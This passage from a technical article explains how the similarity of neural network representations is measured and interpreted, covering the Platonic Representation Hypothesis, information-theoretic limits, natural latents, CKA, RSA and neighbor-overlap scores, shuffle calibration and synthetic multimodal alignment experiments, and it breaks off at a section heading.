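Class membership accounts for the difference between steps 3 and 4, and the particular sample accounts for the difference between steps 1 and 3. Shuffling within classes removes I(Z₁; Z₂ | Y), the information that the representations Z₁ and Z₂ still give about each other when the label Y is known, but leaves each representation's relationship to the label intact.

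For the two classifiers with independent errors, shuffling within classes changes nothing on average. They still agree 82% of the time and correlate at 0.64. A full shuffle lowers these figures to 50% and zero. If two classifiers are also right 90% of the time but always fail on the same samples, they agree on every sample. Shuffling within classes lowers their agreement to 82%. This drop of 18 percentage points comes from whatever makes the same samples hard for both.

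For the phone networks, the test would need to use held-out recordings or an earlier layer. If the last layer has collapsed on the training data, all the minutes recorded on trains have nearly the same features, so exchanging these minutes changes little even if earlier layers distinguish them well.

Both a drop in similarity and the absence of one also need careful interpretation. If every train in the data gave off the same hum and both sensors picked it up, the networks would share a physical cue, but re-pairing wouldn't reveal it because the hum would be the same in every minute on a train. A drop in similarity could come from something irrelevant to the task, such as how the owner held the phone that day. Re-pairing only minutes from the same day would test that explanation. If the similarity then stayed as high as with the correct pairing, the day would account for what the networks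 have in common beyond the label.

### The argument from a common world

Common labels can't explain why a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text would come to resemble each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give a more ambitious explanation. They regard different inputs as views of one world and argue that networks converge on the same statistical model of that world as they improve. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. They describe three pressures toward convergence:

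- Breadth of tasks. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks that can do more have fewer ways to differ.
- Capacity. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it and to find it.
- Simplicity. Networks tend toward simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways but will probably choose one of the few simple ones.

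These pressures are much weaker for the phone networks than for large general models. Telling eight modes of transport apart is one narrow task, and Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, because a narrow task may allow shortcuts. The capacity argument depends on both networks having the same best representation, which requires both inputs to contain the information that representation encodes. The pressure toward simplicity could even make the networks less alike, since the simplest sign of a train may be different in each signal.

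Huh and colleagues also show mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealized world. Their derivation goes like this:

1. The world is a series of separate events. Each sensor records them by a fixed one-to-one rule, so the same event always gives the same reading and different events give different readings.
2. A network sees pairs of readings from one sensor. It learns to tell pairs recorded close together in time from pairs recorded at unrelated times.
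3. To do this as well as possible, it gives readings a and b features whose dot product is f(a)·f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c. Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and c is a constant.
4. A one-to-one rule only renames the events. It doesn't change how often any two of them occur together, so the right-hand side is the same for every sensor apart from the constant.

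The logarithm in step 3 is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their pointwise mutual information is 2 bits. The dot products determine all the distances between features, and the constant cancels out of those distances. Two networks that reach this solution would therefore arrange the events in exactly the same way, even if neither had received the other's data.

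Huh and colleagues worked out which colors tend to occur together in small photographs and compared this pattern with how language models represent color words. The two patterns were roughly the same, and both resembled how people perceive colors. Color is a favorable case for finding such similarity because people write about the same colors that cameras record.

The derivation covers only a particular kind of learner. The phone networks trained on labels, not on which readings occur close together in time, so it doesn't apply to them directly. And even two learners of the right kind may end up with different distances. Shi and colleagues compare two common contrastive training objectives in a simplified model with finitely many inputs. As the training data grow, one learner recovers the squared distance D between two inputs, while the other learns

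g(D) = 2(1 − e^(−D/(2t))),

where t is a setting called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 4 become 1.26 and 1.96. The second learner still puts the farther pair farther apart, but the ratio shrinks from 4 to about 1.6. Both learners therefore find the same nearest neighbors for every sample, while their CKA stays below 1. Simulations of the simplified models confirmed the main predictions, but several failed for trained networks outside the theory's assumptions.

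In the Platonic version of the hypothesis, networks converge on the distances between samples. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian" version in which they converge only on which samples are close to one another. The Platonic version implies the Aristotelian one, since identical distances give identical neighbors, but the reverse doesn't hold. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have also not agreed on what the common representation would be.

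Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, also raise a philosophical objection, that similar geometry doesn't establish what the representations are about. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a related difficulty the disjunction problem. If an internal state usually responds to dogs but sometimes to a horse in bad light, its correlations alone don't settle whether it represents dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses. Similarly, a pair of matching "train" features might stand for trains, electric motors or long smooth journeys. Landau and Keren conclude that settling what a state represents requires studying how the rest of the system uses it. The projection test in the phone experiment does this, but only for the choice among eight labels.

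### Views that lose information

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation holds only when every view contains all the information about the underlying events. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its color. The argument fails in the earlier four-situation example because the magnetometer distinguishes standing still, cycling, riding an electric bicycle and taking the subway, while the accelerometer detects only whether the phone is shaking.

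Suppose that two nearby moments belong to the same situation with probability 0.7, and that each of the other three follows with probability 0.1. The derivation then gives the two networks these targets for the dot products, in bits and leaving out the constant:

| Pair of moments | Magnetometer network | Accelerometer network |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle and bicycle | 1.49 | 0.68 |
| Bicycle and electric bicycle | −1.32 | 0.68 |
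| Bicycle and standing still | −1.32 | −1.32 |

The two kinds of bicycle produce the same accelerometer signal, so the accelerometer network gives them the same features. The magnetometer network keeps them as far apart as a bicycle and standing still. Both networks encode shaking, but only the magnetometer network encodes the motor. More data and larger networks wouldn't remove this difference, because each network has already found the best solution for its own sensor.

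For such cases, Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two representations align only up to a limit set by the mutual information between their inputs and by each model's capacity. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* uses a framework in which the maps from reality to data may be one-to-one, lose information or include random noise. The paper bounds stitching error for a given degree of alignment, but doesn't show that separate training will produce that alignment.

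### Mutual information and common information

A basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, supports the idea of a limit. It states that processing a signal cannot add information about anything outside it. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the features that two trained networks compute from the sensor signals X₁ and X₂, then

I(Z₁; Z₂) ≤ I(X₁; X₂)

I(Z₁; Y) ≤ I(X₁; Y)

Training both networks on the same labels doesn't change this. The labels influence the weights, but once training ends, the features of a new recording depend only on that recording. If two sensors' signals were independent, their networks' features on new data would be independent too.

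This upper limit may be far above what the networks share. For example, both signals might record how the owner's hand trembles, which counts toward I(X₁; X₂) even if neither network keeps it. Also, the inequality applies only to total information, and the information a linear probe can use may increase from layer to layer.

Mutual information has another drawback here: it measures an amount of shared information without picking out anything that is shared. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, point out that one generally can't divide two signals into a common part and two private parts so that the common part contains exactly their mutual information. They use a stricter quantity, Gács–Körner common information:

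C(X₁; X₂) = max H(Z), where Z = f(X₁) = g(X₂)

Here f and g are fixed functions, and H(Z) is the entropy of Z, the average number of bits needed to specify its value. Z is the most detailed description that two people, one with only the first signal and one with only the second, could each compute and always agree on. H(Z) can never exceed the mutual information between the two signals.

The outputs of the two classifiers that are right 90% of the time have 0.32 bits of mutual information, but their Gács–Körner common information is zero. The mutual information is less than the 0.53 bits that each output has about the label, as it must be, because the outputs are connected only through the label. The common information is zero because none of the four percentages in the earlier table is zero, so every pair of outputs can occur. Since "yes, yes" can occur, f(yes) must equal g(yes). Likewise,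 "yes, no" requires f(yes) to equal g(no), and "no, yes" requires f(no) to equal g(yes). All the values are therefore the same, so Z is a constant and contains no information.

In the four-situation example, both sensors detect shaking without error, so the mutual information and the common information both equal one bit. If the accelerometer misread shaking once in a million moments, in either direction, the mutual information would still be about 0.99998 bits, but the common information would fall to zero. This makes the strict definition too fragile for real sensors. Kleinman and colleagues let f and g be random rather than fixed functions and, in training, penalize disagreement between the two sides' descriptions instead of forbidding it.

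They also give a condition under which the common information consists of exactly the common factors. Each signal must be a reversible mixture of the common factors and its own private factors, and all of these factors must be independent. Shaham and Lederman's two cameras roughly meet this condition, with the bulldog's angle as the common factor. Phone data may violate it. If the owner put the phone down on every train and nowhere else, each sensor would reveal the same fact in a different way, and that fact would count as common under the definition.

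### Natural latents

The quantities so far describe the signals. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two learners' internal variables must correspond. A latent variable, or latent, is something that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the temperature of a gas. In their setup, two learners, Alice and Bob, each model two observations, X₁ and X₂. The setup has two assumptions:

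- Agreement: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: each learner's latent explains everything that connects the observations, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known.

The theorem is that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers meets one more condition:

- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

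Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Temperature is nearly natural for two distant parts of a gas, because either part alone is enough to estimate it closely (redundancy) and the detailed motions of the two parts are independent given the temperature (mediation).

Redundancy is enough because if X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's latent, they have that information in common. Bob's latent explains everything they have in common, so it must contain that information. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once it is known, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if each observation alone determines it.

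Exact redundancy is the Gács–Körner requirement that f(X₁) = g(X₂). Mediation also requires that nothing else connects the observations. An exact natural latent therefore exists only when the common information equals the mutual information. In the four-situation example, shaking is an exact natural latent. In the example with 90% accuracy, the label mediates between the two classifiers' outputs but isn't redundant, because seeing one output leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label.

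Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also allows small errors, which makes it more useful for real data than the strict definition of common information. Suppose the owner stays on or off the train for 11 minutes, and each classifier gives 11 answers with independent errors. A majority vote of one classifier's answers would be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000, and the remaining uncertainty about the label would fall to roughly 0.004 bits. The label would then be nearly natural, although the Gács–Körner common information would still be zero. On a real trip, errors in neighboring minutes would probably be correlated, so the vote would need more minutes to reach the same accuracy.

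The theorem doesn't cover the phone networks as they stand, because Alice and Bob each model both observations, while a single-sensor network models only one. Redundancy guarantees that each sensor's signal contains a natural latent, so each network could compute it, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use natural latents, because they are the smallest variables that connect the observations and the largest that can be determined from either observation alone. They present this as an intuition rather than a theorem.

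Real learners agree only approximately, which is a further problem. An earlier post from the same research project, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, gives a counterexample. Alice is almost certain that a channel copies a million random bits from input to output. Bob is almost certain that the input and output are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to turn one's beliefs into the other's. Although 50 bits is tiny compared with the million in the channel, Alice's natural latent contains all million bits and Bob's contains none.

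Some readers replied that this is how it should be, because a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change which concepts a scientist uses, even though the paper contains little information compared with the system it describes. Another reader doubted that two models trained on somewhat different data would disagree this way. The post also describes a way to construct natural latents that stay similar when the learners' beliefs are similar, but the guarantee weakens as the number of observed variables grows. For sensors, the counterexample mainly shows that a small average difference between two models' predictions doesn't guarantee similar internal variables.

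*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a later paper on natural latents, recommends searching data for three variables such that any two are independent given the third. This test doesn't require knowing the latent in advance. Networks trained on three different sensors could supply the candidate variables. However, three classifiers that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would fail the test. Conditioning on one classifier's answer lowers the correlation between the other two only from 0.64 to 0.39, because a single answer is too unreliable to substitute for the label.

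## How similarity is scored and what chance produces

Two trained networks never match exactly, so researchers need a score for how closely they match. They also need to know what score two unrelated networks would get, because for some measures it is far from zero. A centered kernel alignment (CKA) score of 0.5, for example, can mean substantial agreement or none, depending on that baseline.

### CKA, RSA and neighbor overlap

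CCA, the measure used in the phone experiment, matches weighted sums of features. Three other common scores compare relations between samples. Each takes two tables of features, X and Y, with one row for each of n paired samples. The tables can have different numbers of columns because the scores only compare how each network arranges the samples.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products. After subtracting the average from every column, let K = XXᵀ hold the dot products between all pairs of samples in the first network, and let L = YYᵀ hold those in the second. In its linear form, which Kornblith and colleagues use by default,

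CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where the sums run over all i and j, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between K and L, with each treated as one long list of numbers. It runs from 0 to 1.

Rotating a representation or enlarging it evenly doesn't change its CKA with another, but stretching it in one direction does. CKA also gives much more weight to directions with large variance. If one direction has 10 times the spread of another in both networks, its variance is 100 times as large, and agreement along it counts 10,000 times as much. Kornblith and colleagues defend this weighting by arguing that gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first along directions of large variance, and that these directions are similar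 in networks trained from different random starting points. But a network may keep something the task needs, such as a faint sign of an electric motor, in a direction with little variance, where it would hardly affect CKA.

CKA also depends on how many of a network's features encode the same information. Suppose one network has two uncorrelated features with equal variance, and another has the same two features but nine copies of the first. Both contain the same information, yet their CKA is only 0.78. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that exact agreement in a weaker sense does not determine two representations' CKA, because rescaled, duplicated or redundant features change the score.

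Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares distances. One computes the distance between every two samples in each network, ranks the n(n − 1)/2 distances from shortest to longest, and correlates the two sets of ranks:

RSA = corr(rank(Dˣ), rank(Dʸ)).

Here Dˣ and Dʸ list the distances between samples in the two networks. Laakso and Cottrell used an early version to compare color networks, correlating the distances themselves. Correlating their ranks instead keeps the score the same under any change that preserves the order of the distances, such as compressing the long ones. But RSA gives every pair of samples equal weight, and most pairs are far apart. With 1,024 samples, a sample's ten nearest neighbors make up only about 1% of its pairs, so RSA mainly reflects the coarse arrangement of the samples.

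Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap covers only that 1%. Let Nₓ(i) be the k samples closest to sample i in the first network, and N_y(i) the k closest in the second. The score is the average share of neighbors in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |Nₓ(i) ∩ N_y(i)| / k.

It depends on which samples are the nearest neighbors but not on how near they are or how the more distant samples are arranged.

### Four samples, three scores

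A small example shows how far these scores can diverge. Suppose two networks each compute two features for the same four minutes of travel, two by bicycle and two by train:

| | Bicycle 1 | Bicycle 2 | Train 1 | Train 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (10, 0) | (10, 1) |
| Second network | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | (5, 4) | (5, 0) |

In both networks, the nearest neighbor of each bicycle minute is the other bicycle minute, and the same is true of the trains. The neighbor overlap with k = 1 is therefore a perfect 1, even though the distances differ greatly. In the first network, a minute's nearest neighbor is ten times closer than any other sample, while in the second, the nearest neighbor is 4 away and the next sample is 5 away.

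RSA is only 0.5. In the first network, Bicycle 1 is slightly closer to Train 1 (10) than to Train 2 (10.05). In the second network, it is closer to Train 2 (5) than to Train 1 (6.4). Ranking ignores how small the difference in the first network is, so this reversal lowers the score a lot.

The two networks have a CKA similarity score of 0.84. Both separate bicycles from trains along their first feature, which accounts for most of the variance. Their second features are uncorrelated, which lowers the score because the second network's second feature varies nearly as much as its first.

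These three scores describe the same two networks, so a score means little unless one knows which measure produced it.

### Why wide representations look alike

Four samples are enough to illustrate what the scores measure but far too few to show that two networks have anything in common. Even with a thousand samples, chance can produce a high score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić identify the width of the representations (their number of features) and the number of layers researchers search as sources of this false similarity.

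The effect of width is easiest to calculate for "white" features, which all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. Suppose two unrelated networks each have d white features. CKA compares the covariances between the two networks with those inside each network, so its chance level takes three steps:

1. The true covariance between a feature of the first network and a feature of the second is zero. An estimate from n samples still misses zero by a random amount, whose average square is 1/(n − 1). There are d × d such pairs, so the numerator is about d²/n.
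2. Inside one network, the variances of the d features contribute about d to the sum of squares. The chance covariances between different features add about d²/n. Since both networks have the same width, the denominator is about d + d²/n.
3. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d).

Gröger and colleagues prove that two completely unrelated networks get a CKA of about 0.5 when there are as many features as samples, and 0.89 when there are eight times as many.

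This happens because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. Each sample's dot product with itself is then much larger than its dot products with other samples. K and L both have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike even though the networks' representations are unrelated.

*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports the same problem in practice. Adding random noise to a representation or shuffling the samples raised its ordinary CKA with another representation, although neither creates any real correspondence. Debiased CKA, a corrected version that leaves out each sample's dot product with itself, did not rise.

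The bias remains when two networks do share something. Suppose half of each feature's variance comes from a signal common to both networks and the other half is unrelated. With unlimited samples, CKA would be 0.25. By the same calculation as above, it is about 0.63 when there are as many features as samples, and Gröger and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 as the networks get wider. A researcher who compared small networks and then large ones on the same samples could see similarity rise even if the large networks shared no more than the small ones.

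Real features are not white, and this usually makes the bias smaller. Shi and colleagues give a chance level that holds for any features, averaged over all ways of shuffling the pairs:

average CKA = √(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1).

PR is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along a representation's principal directions. It measures how many directions the samples effectively vary in. If one direction holds half the variance and hundreds of others divide the rest evenly, the participation ratio is only about 4. With 1,024 samples, two such networks would have a chance level of about 0.004, however many features they had. The simple formula d/(n + d) can therefore warn of possible bias, but the actual bias has to be calculated from the features themselves.

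For the phone networks, the bias would be small. Even if all 128 features were white, the 3,310 validation segments would give a chance level of about 0.04. With 100 paired recordings, the chance level for the same networks could reach 0.56.

Neighbor overlap has a much lower chance level. If two networks are unrelated, a sample's k nearest neighbors in the first network are no more likely than any other samples to be among its k nearest neighbors in the second. Each has a k/(n − 1) chance, so the expected overlap is also k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. The chance level doesn't depend on the number of features.

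RSA has no such bias either. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, its chance level stayed near zero at every width, because shuffling gives every pair of samples the same expected rank and a correlation subtracts the average rank before comparing the rankings.

### Searching many layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks should correspond, so they commonly score every layer of one against every layer of the other and report the highest score. Even when all the scores are due to chance, the highest will be above a typical one.

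Comparing every layer of one 24-layer network with every layer of another gives 576 scores. If chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of the 576 would on average be about three standard deviations above the mean. For two networks with two layers each, the best of the four scores would be only about one standard deviation above it. Neighboring layers in a real network resemble each other, so the 576 comparisons amount to fewer independent tries, but the best chance score still tends to rise with depth.

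The biases from width and depth add up, because width raises the chance score for each pair of layers above zero and depth adds more pairs from which to take the highest score. Gröger and colleagues showed this with artificial networks whose layers were tables of random numbers, with eight times as many features as samples. The highest CKA rose as the number of layers grew from 2 to 128, even though the layers had no real similarity. Since larger networks are usually both wider and deeper, raw scores can rise with network size because of chance alone, even if the networks are not becoming more alike.

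### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by measuring what chance produces for the networks at hand. Their procedure works with any score that has a known maximum, usually 1:

1. Compute the statistic that the study will report. If this is the highest CKA over all pairs of layers, compute that.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second network's tables, in the same way for every layer. Nearly every sample now has the wrong partner, but each network's own features are unchanged.
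3. Compute the same statistic again, including the search for the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Sort the shuffled scores together with the original score and read off a threshold τ near the top. With 200 shuffles and a 5% error rate, τ is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores.
6. Rescale the original score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

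calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

A raw CKA of 0.6 becomes a calibrated score of 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, and 0.58 if the threshold is 0.05. Unrelated networks get a calibrated score above zero at most 5% of the time.

Step 3 has to repeat the search because the search also raises the score. In the simulations with random layers, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the best result still gave scores that grew with depth. Repeating the whole search removed this growth.

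Gröger and colleagues also tested the correction on real networks, comparing image networks of different widths from the same family on the same 1,024 images. The threshold rose with the combined width of the two networks (correlation 0.88). For CKA, the calibrated scores closely matched those of debiased CKA, whose chance level is exactly zero. Shuffling also works for scores that nobody has derived a correction for.

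However, calibrating a maximum can introduce its own distortion. Shi and colleagues point out that the pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, and this may not be the pair that matches best. Suppose two small networks have a highest CKA of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.1, giving a calibrated score of 0.22. Two larger networks reach 0.4 in a pair of layers whose chance level is also 0.1, but another, wider pair has a chance level of 0.3. This sets the threshold, so their calibrated score is only 0.14. The larger networks score lower even though their best layers match better, so a fall in calibrated CKA with size doesn't by itself show that larger networks are less alike. Choosing the layers in advance or using debiased CKA avoids this problem. Neighbor overlap is much less vulnerable to it because its chance level is the same in every layer.

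The shuffle also assumes that the samples are interchangeable, but consecutive minutes of one train trip are not. They resemble each other in both sensors' recordings, so a few long trips that happen to line up can produce a high score. Shuffling single minutes breaks up the trips and makes such coincidences look rarer than they are. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped samples. Here, one could cut the phone recordings into long blocks of equal length and shuffle the blocks.

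### What a calibrated score leaves open

Calibration tests whether two networks have anything in common. Networks trained on the same labels nearly always will, and a positive result gives little information about what they share.

Two networks can score above chance even if they agree only on the labels. Suppose an accelerometer network and a magnetometer network each sort 1,024 minutes perfectly into eight modes of transport, with 128 minutes per mode, but arrange the minutes within each mode in unrelated ways. A minute's ten nearest neighbors then always come from the 127 others with the same label, so the expected overlap is 10/127, or 0.079. This is eight times the chance level, and the calibrated score would be clearly above zero, at about 0.07.

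CKA can be even more misleading here, because it equals 1 when both networks have undergone complete neural collapse, and calibration does not lower that score.

Re-pairing samples within each class, as described earlier, shows how much of the overlap comes from the labels. In the example, the expected overlap would stay at 0.079, so the labels account for all of it. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* also lists a class-conditional variant of CKA.

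A score that passes this test could still reflect coarse categories within a label, such as whether a train is moving or standing at a station. Researchers could also record that category and shuffle only among moving trains, then only among trains moving at similar speeds. If the true pairing still scores higher, the networks share information finer than the categories tested. But this method can only rule out categories that someone has recorded.

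### From weak criteria to strong ones

The choice of score also determines how much a good result could show. Shi and colleagues arrange the possible kinds of agreement by strength. In this table, exact agreement on any row implies exact agreement on all the rows above it, as long as no two distances within a network are equal:

| What the two networks agree on | Score based on it |
|---|---|
| Which samples belong to the same connected group when each is linked to its k nearest neighbors | |
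| Each sample's k nearest neighbors | Neighbor overlap |
| Each sample's ranking of all the others by distance | |
| The order of all distances | RSA |
| All squared distances, up to rescaling and an added constant | Correlation of squared distances |
| All distances, up to rescaling | CKA |
| All distances exactly | |

CKA belongs near the bottom because the squared distances determine the centered dot products, and vice versa. Some kinds of agreement can't be ranked in a single line, so Shi and colleagues use a lattice, an ordering that can branch. For example, two networks can have the same minimum spanning tree (the shortest set of links that connects all the samples) but different neighbors, or the same neighbors but different trees.

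These implications don't hold in reverse. In the example with four minutes of travel, the neighbors agreed perfectly but the order of distances didn't. Even when the rankings from every sample are identical, the overall order of distances can differ. Shi and colleagues give an example with four points that nearly form a rectangle. The top side has length 2, and the bottom side has length 2.1 in one version and 1.9 in the other. From each point, the other three are in the same order of distance in both versions, but the longer of the two sides changes.

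Two representations can have all their distances in the same order and still have a low CKA. The two contrastive learners described earlier, with squared distances D and g(D), order their distances identically, so their RSA is 1. But when the temperature t is very low, nearly all of the second learner's samples are almost equally far apart. Shi and colleagues show that CKA then approaches √(PR/(n − 1)), where PR is the participation ratio of the first learner's representation. For a participation ratio of 4 and 1,024 samples, CKA is about 0.06, and a researcher who measured only CKA would conclude that the two learners had almost nothing in common.

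Random disagreement lowers CKA much less than this kind of bending can. Shi and colleagues show that adding independent noise to the squared distances divides CKA by about √(1 + r²), where r is the size of the noise relative to the spread of the centered squared distances. Noise half as large as the spread lowers CKA by only about 11%, but it could replace many of a sample's nearest neighbors, because the tenth and eleventh neighbors are usually at almost the same distance.

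For this reason, the ordering in the table holds only for exact agreement. In practice, researchers accept a score above some cutoff, and two networks can then score high on a strong criterion but low on a weak one. Suppose two networks both place 512 bicycle minutes and 512 train minutes in two clusters whose centers are 10 apart. Within each cluster, the samples scatter at random with a standard deviation of 1 along each of two features, and the two networks' scatter is unrelated. Their CKA is about 0.92, because the difference between bicycles and trains dominates the score. Their overlap for ten neighbors is only 10/511, or 0.02, because the networks agree on little more than which cluster each minute belongs to.

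A study therefore has to report the measure, the number of neighbors and samples, the layers and the calibration along with the score. Shi and colleagues argue that studies of the same pretrained networks have reached conflicting conclusions partly because they made these choices differently. They propose the Lattice Representation Hypothesis, which uses the whole set of criteria two networks meet, rather than a single number, to describe what they share.

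Huh and colleagues' idealized derivation of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis concerns the last row of the table, but their main evidence for it is neighbor overlap, which is in the second row. A few broad categories could be enough to produce an overlap above chance.

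## Experiments that control how much the inputs share

A similarity score between networks trained on a phone's accelerometer and magnetometer is hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly which facts about a journey both sensors record. One way to avoid this problem is to use artificial data. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, built datasets in which they chose what the two inputs had in common and what the label depended on. They then trained a network on each input separately and measured how similar the two networks became.

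### Inputs built from known features

Each sample starts as three blocks of random zeros and ones, all independent of one another. The block x_r goes into both inputs, x_u1 only into the first and x_u2 only into the second:

x₁ = [x_r, x_u1]

x₂ = φ([x_r, x_u2])

Here φ is a neural network that scrambles the second input's features so that they look different from the first input's. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues assume that φ is one-to-one, so it loses no information. The more layers φ has, the more the two inputs differ in form.

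The label is a nonlinear function of eight features. R of these come from the common block, and the other U = 8 − R come from the unique blocks, split as evenly as possible between the two inputs. Varying U from 0 to 8 gives nine levels of uniqueness. No version of the label uses more than eight common features or more than four unique features from either input, so 12 features per input are enough.

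The paper illustrates the idea with labels that depend on only two bits. The table adds a case with two common bits. It also gives the CKA the networks would have if their only feature were their answer, which is the squared correlation between their answers.

| The label is 1 when at least one of these bits is 1 | First network's errors | Second network's errors | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two common bits | None | None | 1 |
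| A common bit and a bit unique to the first input | None | 2 of 8 cases | 0.33 |
| One bit unique to each input | 2 of 8 cases | 2 of 8 cases | 0 |

U counts features by where they appear. Under the definition that Liang and colleagues adopt, everything that either unique bit in the last row reveals on its own would instead count as shared. Counting by where features appear suits this question better, because the two networks' answers in that row are uncorrelated.

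Tjandrasuwita and colleagues trained a one-layer network on the first input and networks with one to ten layers on the second. They repeated the experiment from five random starting points and scored each pair of networks by the highest CKA between a layer of one and a layer of the other.

### Difference in form and difference in content

The highest alignment that any pair reached fell as unique information (U) rose. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues measured how consistently it fell using Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 when one quantity always falls as the other rises. The correlation between U and the highest alignment ranged from −0.83 to −1.00, depending on the depth of φ. SVCCA and neighbor overlap gave nearly the same results. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the drop, which the paper shows only in charts.

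In networks with random weights, which serve as a control, alignment stayed the same at every level of uniqueness except when the dataset was fully unique. The decline in the trained networks must therefore come mostly from what they learned to keep for the task, rather than from the inputs.

Alignment also fell when the inputs differed in form. Even when the label used only common features, so that both inputs contained everything the task required, the highest alignment fell as the depth of φ increased (rank correlation −0.92). Deeper networks could make up for this. With U = 0, alignment rose with the number of layers the second network had beyond those of φ (rank correlation 0.84). This correlation was weaker at higher U, at 0.74 for U = 2, 0.43 for U = 4, 0.49 for U = 6 and −0.05 for U = 8.

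This fits the distinction between total and usable information. Scrambling the features leaves the total unchanged but makes them harder for a shallow network to extract. Extra layers can undo the scrambling, but they can't recover a feature that the input doesn't contain. In the phone example, shaking reaches the two sensors in different forms, so better networks might represent it more similarly. The sensors' data also differ in content, because the accelerometer doesn't register the motor's field, and a larger accelerometer network still couldn't detect it.

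Chance probably explains little of this. A deeper network offers more layers from which to pick the highest score, and Tjandrasuwita and colleagues did not check for this bias by shuffling samples and repeating the search, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends. But the bias would also make alignment rise with depth at U = 8, where it didn't. Chance scores should also be low because the networks are only 12 features wide. With 512 samples, ordinary CKA between unrelated white features of that width would be about 0.02, and the published version of their paper uses an unbiased CKA.

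A more serious complication is that accuracy falls along with the shared information. With a three-layer φ, performance dropped from roughly 0.9 at U = 0 to 0.6 at U = 8, because each network lacked features that the label depended on. Lower accuracy alone tends to make networks less alike. For the two classifiers with independent errors described earlier, the correlation would fall from 0.64 to 0.04 if each were right only 60% of the time.

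Because the features are known, this setup allows tests that the phone experiment couldn't. Probes could test which of the eight features each network encodes. Re-pairing samples that have the same label but different common bits could test whether the networks share those bits or only the label. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues report only similarity and performance, so their results don't show which features each network encodes or whether the networks share more than the label.

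### When similarity predicts performance

Huh and colleagues expect better networks to be more alike. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues tested this by correlating the alignment of networks trained on the same dataset with their performance. These are the correlations for three depths of φ:

| Unique features in the label | φ with 3 layers | φ with 6 layers | φ with 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
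| 1 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 6 | −0.19 | 0.36 | −0.35 |
| 7 | −0.22 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 8 | −0.01 | −0.30 | 0.13 |

When the label depends on features common to both inputs, learning more of them makes a network better at the task and more similar to its counterpart. But a network can also improve by learning features unique to its own input, which its counterpart cannot learn, if the label depends on them. Deeper networks performed better at every level of uniqueness, so they were still learning even when they did not become more similar.

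The negative correlations are weaker evidence than the median correlation's fall toward zero. In their main analysis, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues computed a separate correlation for each depth of φ and each random starting point, so each correlation is based on about ten networks. Correlations computed from ten pairs of unrelated numbers vary around zero with a standard deviation of about a third, so some would be negative even if alignment and performance were unrelated.

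### Damaged and rewritten captions

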